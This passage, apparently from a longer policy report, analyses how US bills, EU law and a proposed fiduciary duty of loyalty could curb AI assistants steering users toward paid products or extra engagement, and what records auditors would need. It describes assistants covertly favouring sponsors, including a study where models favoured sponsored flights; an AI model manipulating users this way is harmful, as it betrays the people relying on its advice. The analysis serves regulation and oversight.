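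The bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money, data or other benefits, so it probably doesn't cover a provider promoting its own subscription or its own shoes. But it does require disclosure when an answer draws on a source that a third party supplied under a commercial arrangement. If a provider pays a newspaper for its articles, every answer that uses them might need a notice, even though the newspaper isn't promoting anything, and users would soon learn to ignore the notices.

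In *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), the congressman's office supports the bill by citing a study by Wu and colleagues, saying that almost all models favoured sponsored flights. This appears to overstate the results slightly. Wu and colleagues also wrote the models' system prompt themselves, so their study supports the bill as a precaution, not as a response to proven conduct. Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of these bills.

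### European rules on manipulation and advertising

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. All of the following must be true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision.
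3. The person makes a decision that they otherwise wouldn't have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Recommending the 140-dollar shoes could meet the first three conditions if the assistant hid the commission, but overpaying for shoes is unlikely to count as significant harm, the fourth condition. An assistant that led someone with no money for rent into a ruinous loan could meet it. The Act also separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again with a threshold of significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of targeting people in dire financial need with predatory financial products. The Act's preamble says that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself.

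The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, suits the shoe example much better because it has no threshold of significant harm. A practice can be unlawful if it misleads or unduly pressures the average consumer in a way that is likely to change a purchasing decision. Hiding a commercial purpose can count as a misleading omission. The directive also bans some practices in all cases, including showing search results without clearly disclosing payment for a higher ranking. This ban probably covers an assistant that searches for shoes and secretly puts a paying seller first, although a court might have to decide whether a single written recommendation is a "search result".

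The directive may apply even when nobody buys anything, because the Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service among the decisions that the directive protects. A regulator could therefore challenge a deceptive message that tries to keep a user talking at the end of a free conversation, though it would be harder to challenge an honest offer to write a training plan.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and to say who paid for them and why each user sees them. It bans advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or religion, and bans showing minors any advertisement based on profiling. An advertisement on Instagram comes under these rules even if a chat with Meta AI helped to select it. But the law defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and an assistant that answers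 one person privately doesn't obviously fit that definition.

An assistant's search function could still count as a search engine. Once the European Commission formally designates a search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the company must keep a public archive of advertisements, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025.

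### Limits on collecting personal data, and a planned law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and restricts reusing that data for incompatible purposes. This resembles the earlier test of whether the advice requires the user to disclose something, but under the law, need depends on the company's purpose, not the user's. A provider could therefore state that it collects data for advertising as well as for advice.

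It would then need a legal basis for the advertising. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a social network can't justify personalised advertising simply as part of its contract with users, which in practice pushes companies toward asking for consent. In another case the following year, it ruled that a company may not advertise using all the data it holds, without limits on time or type. Health data have extra protection, so a provider that learns of a pregnancy through a question about ibuprofen would usually need explicit consent to use that information to advertise prams.

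Regulators have applied these rules to chatbots. Mills reports that Italy fined the company behind Replika 5 million euros, partly because its age checks were inadequate. The United States has no comparable general law. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that Congress should give people control over their data and create an agency to enforce that control.

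The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes a year or more. Until then, much European law on engagement tactics depends on general terms such as "undue influence", which regulators must apply case by case.

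### Rules that reach encouragement to work more

None of these laws specifically prohibits encouraging people to work more. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects people only when they act outside their trade or profession, so it doesn't help the analyst who accepts an offer to turn her sales summary into slides. California's law requires break reminders from companion chatbots, but it excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as productivity. The AI Act's ban does protect workers, but it doesn't cover a polite offer to make slides, because the offer is neither manipulative nor significantly harmful.

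Labour law regulates working time through duties on the employer, and the AI provider that earns money from the additional use has no corresponding duty. EU rules limit the average working week to 48 hours, with some exceptions, and require eleven hours of rest a day. In the United States, an employer who knowingly lets hourly staff work extra time generally has to pay for it, whether a manager or an AI assistant suggested the work. But many American office workers are exempt from overtime pay, and neither system limits how much work an employee does in an ordinary eight-hour day.

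### The case for a duty of loyalty

The law could go further and treat the provider as a fiduciary, meaning someone who must act in another person's interest, as a trustee or lawyer must. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies already have such a duty, at least morally, toward people who use an assistant over a long period. The argument runs roughly as follows:

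1. The provider decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, and these choices affect interests central to the user's welfare.
2. The user comes to depend on the provider's judgment as they share more information and get used to the assistant.
3. The user can't see the training data, the tests or the reasons for a change, and so can't check that judgment.
4. The provider invites this reliance by building an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user.
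5. Someone who invites another person to rely on their judgment in this way must not let their own interests govern it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since in a single update OpenAI changed how often a ChatGPT model used teasers. The second is true of a person who has confided in an assistant for two years, but not of someone who asks one question about running shoes. Lange accepts this and limits the argument to extended use, which excludes many of the one-off recommendations where researchers have measured steering most clearly.

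The third premise is weaker where users can judge the advice by its results, as with shoes that cause blisters.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. An employer also has discretion over people who depend on it, but isn't usually their fiduciary. Lange answers that an assistant expresses attention and concern, and that this amounts to a promise to act for the user. That inference seems hasty, because a good salesperson is attentive too. Explicit statements are better evidence of a promise and give users much more to rely on than a friendly tone does. According to dfewer, OpenAI's advertising principles include the sentence "Answers are optimized based on what's most helpful to you."

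If the premises hold, the duty is stricter than consumer law. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture that the trustee profits from. This breaches the duty even if the venture does well, because the client was entitled to a decision free of that interest. Similarly, a provider that let commissions influence its recommendations would breach the duty even if the runner got the best shoes. An investigator would only have to show that the commission influenced the choice, not that anyone was worse off.

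A fiduciary must remove a conflict of interest if possible, neutralise it if not, and stop the activity that creates it if neither works. To neutralise the conflict, Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, having training independently reviewed, recording the reasons for decisions, and naming the people accountable for them. Lange doubts that this will always work, because the company may train the model partly to increase engagement. If it fails for that reason, the company would have to stop training on engagement, but wouldn't necessarily have to shut down the assistant.

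### Whether an assistant is an adviser

One objection to a duty of loyalty is that an assistant is a product. Nobody expects a car to be loyal, and a buyer who dislikes it can choose another. Lange replies that the company provides users with continuing support, not a finished good, and keeps changing what it supplies. This is convincing for a general assistant that someone consults about health, money and work, but much less so for a shoe shop's chatbot, which customers can recognise as a seller.

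The law could assign duties of loyalty by role, as it already does for people. Investment advisers have fiduciary duties to their clients, but car dealers generally have none to buyers. A travel site whose assistant appears to compare all airlines but favours those that pay would be a difficult case. In such cases, the duty should probably depend on how the service presents itself, not on the small print, because otherwise a company could invite people's trust on its home page and disclaim the duty in its terms of use.

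### Whether anyone can define users' interests

*AI loyalty*, an earlier proposal by Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), acknowledges that a legal standard would be difficult to write because what suits one person may harm another. It borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has accidentally arranged dinner with his wife and dinner with the secretary-general for the same evening. A perfectly loyal assistant might delay the secretary-general's plane to solve the problem.

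But a duty of loyalty doesn't require the provider to find the best answer for everyone. Aguirre and colleagues distinguish cases in which the user's interests are unclear from plain disloyalty, such as a poor recommendation that earns the assistant's maker a kickback. A court could test for disloyalty by asking whether the assistant would have made the same recommendation without the payment, which is also Qiu and Mei's test of commercial influence. The court wouldn't need to decide whether a runner choosing shoes should care more about price or cushioning.

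Engagement is harder to judge because people return to an assistant that is habit-forming as well as to one that helps them. Lange separates three kinds of training measure. Loyalty requires training on signals that track real benefit. User satisfaction is an imperfect substitute, and using it becomes disloyal if the company knows where it fails and leaves the failure in place to protect engagement. Training on retention or revenue creates a conflict of interest from the start. One measure can belong to more than one kind, so a regulator would have to examine how the company chose it and what the company did when it diverged from users' interests.

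### Whether the duty would end free assistants

A strict duty of loyalty could remove the advertising income that helps pay for free assistants. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that a company can avoid the conflict by earning money from people's use of the assistant rather than from what the assistant does. It could sell subscriptions or include the assistant in the price of a phone. They concede that the best loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who can afford them.

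These alternatives also don't remove the conflict entirely. Companies that sell subscriptions still gain from locking customers in, and a phone maker profits if its assistant recommends the company's other products. Lange allows companies to make a profit as long as they don't put it ahead of users' welfare. Hardly any business could comply with a stricter rule that counted every interest in keeping customers as disloyalty.

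A narrower duty would allow labelled advertisements but ban payments that change the answer. Providers could still sell advertising space below the answer. They would lose the extra income from steering users, and some might offer a smaller free plan as a result. But if a provider could keep its free plan going only by secretly biasing its advice, users could not judge whether the plan was worth the worse advice.

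Disclosure alone would be a simpler solution, but Aguirre and colleagues expect companies to hide disclosures in terms that nobody reads, or to display so many that people dismiss them. Labels also have only a weak effect on persuasion, which suggests that disclosure would not be enough. The case for a narrow duty is therefore fairly strong. A general ban on commercial interest in engagement is harder to justify, because no one has worked out how to distinguish features that hook users from useful ones in every case.

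### What auditors would need to see

Both the narrow duty and the existing bans on hidden payment depend on proof, which existing outside audits can't provide. An auditor with access to the provider's systems would need four kinds of record:

| Record | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, with every past version | Instructions to favour a sponsor, upsell or ask for personal details | Preferences that the model learned in training |
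| Ranking rules and search logs | Whether payment affects which products reach the model | How the model then describes them |
| Training objectives and data | Whether sales, clicks or return visits count as success | Bias that comes from raters' tastes or famous brands |
| Experiment logs and release decisions | Why the provider kept a feature | Decisions made without a test |

In the running shoe case, the auditor would start with the prompt in use that day, then run the same search again with every payment set to zero. If the 140-dollar pair dropped out of the results, payment had put it there, and the auditor could detect this without thousands of conversations. The auditor could then give the model each list many times to see how much the final recommendation changed.

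Experiment logs would help an auditor most in judging motives. In an invented example, a provider tests closing offers, such as the one to make slides, on half its users. In each half, 71 percent finish their task, but 44 percent of users who see the offers return the next day, compared with 42 percent of the others. If the provider cited the higher return rate in its release note as the reason for keeping the offers, the auditor would have direct evidence of an engagement motive. If the offers had instead raised the share of finished tasks to 75 percent and the provider cited that, the innocent explanation would be much stronger.

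The FTC's order to the seven companies shows that a regulator can demand much of this material. It covers system prompts, how the companies trained and tested their models, what they infer about users from their chats, and research on engagement, including experiments that compare two versions of a product. It doesn't specifically cover how payment affects the ranking of products, so an inquiry into steering would have to add that.

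An assistant's logs contain private conversations, so auditors should use test questions where they can and see real chats only with identifying details removed. Providers will want to keep ranking rules secret from competitors and from sellers who would exploit them. That is a good reason to limit what auditors publish about the rules, but they should still be able to report whether payment changed the answers. A provider can also give an engagement target a harmless name, such as "user value", so auditors need the formula and data behind such scores.

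Auditors also need independence. Lange argues that people who review a company's monitoring of harm should have no commercial ties to it and should be free to publish their findings. Under the Digital Services Act, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, subject to rules on independence. A regulator could instead collect a fee from providers and assign the auditors itself. It should also require providers to keep old prompts, ranking rules and test results for several years, because users may not suspect steering until long after the provider has replaced the model.
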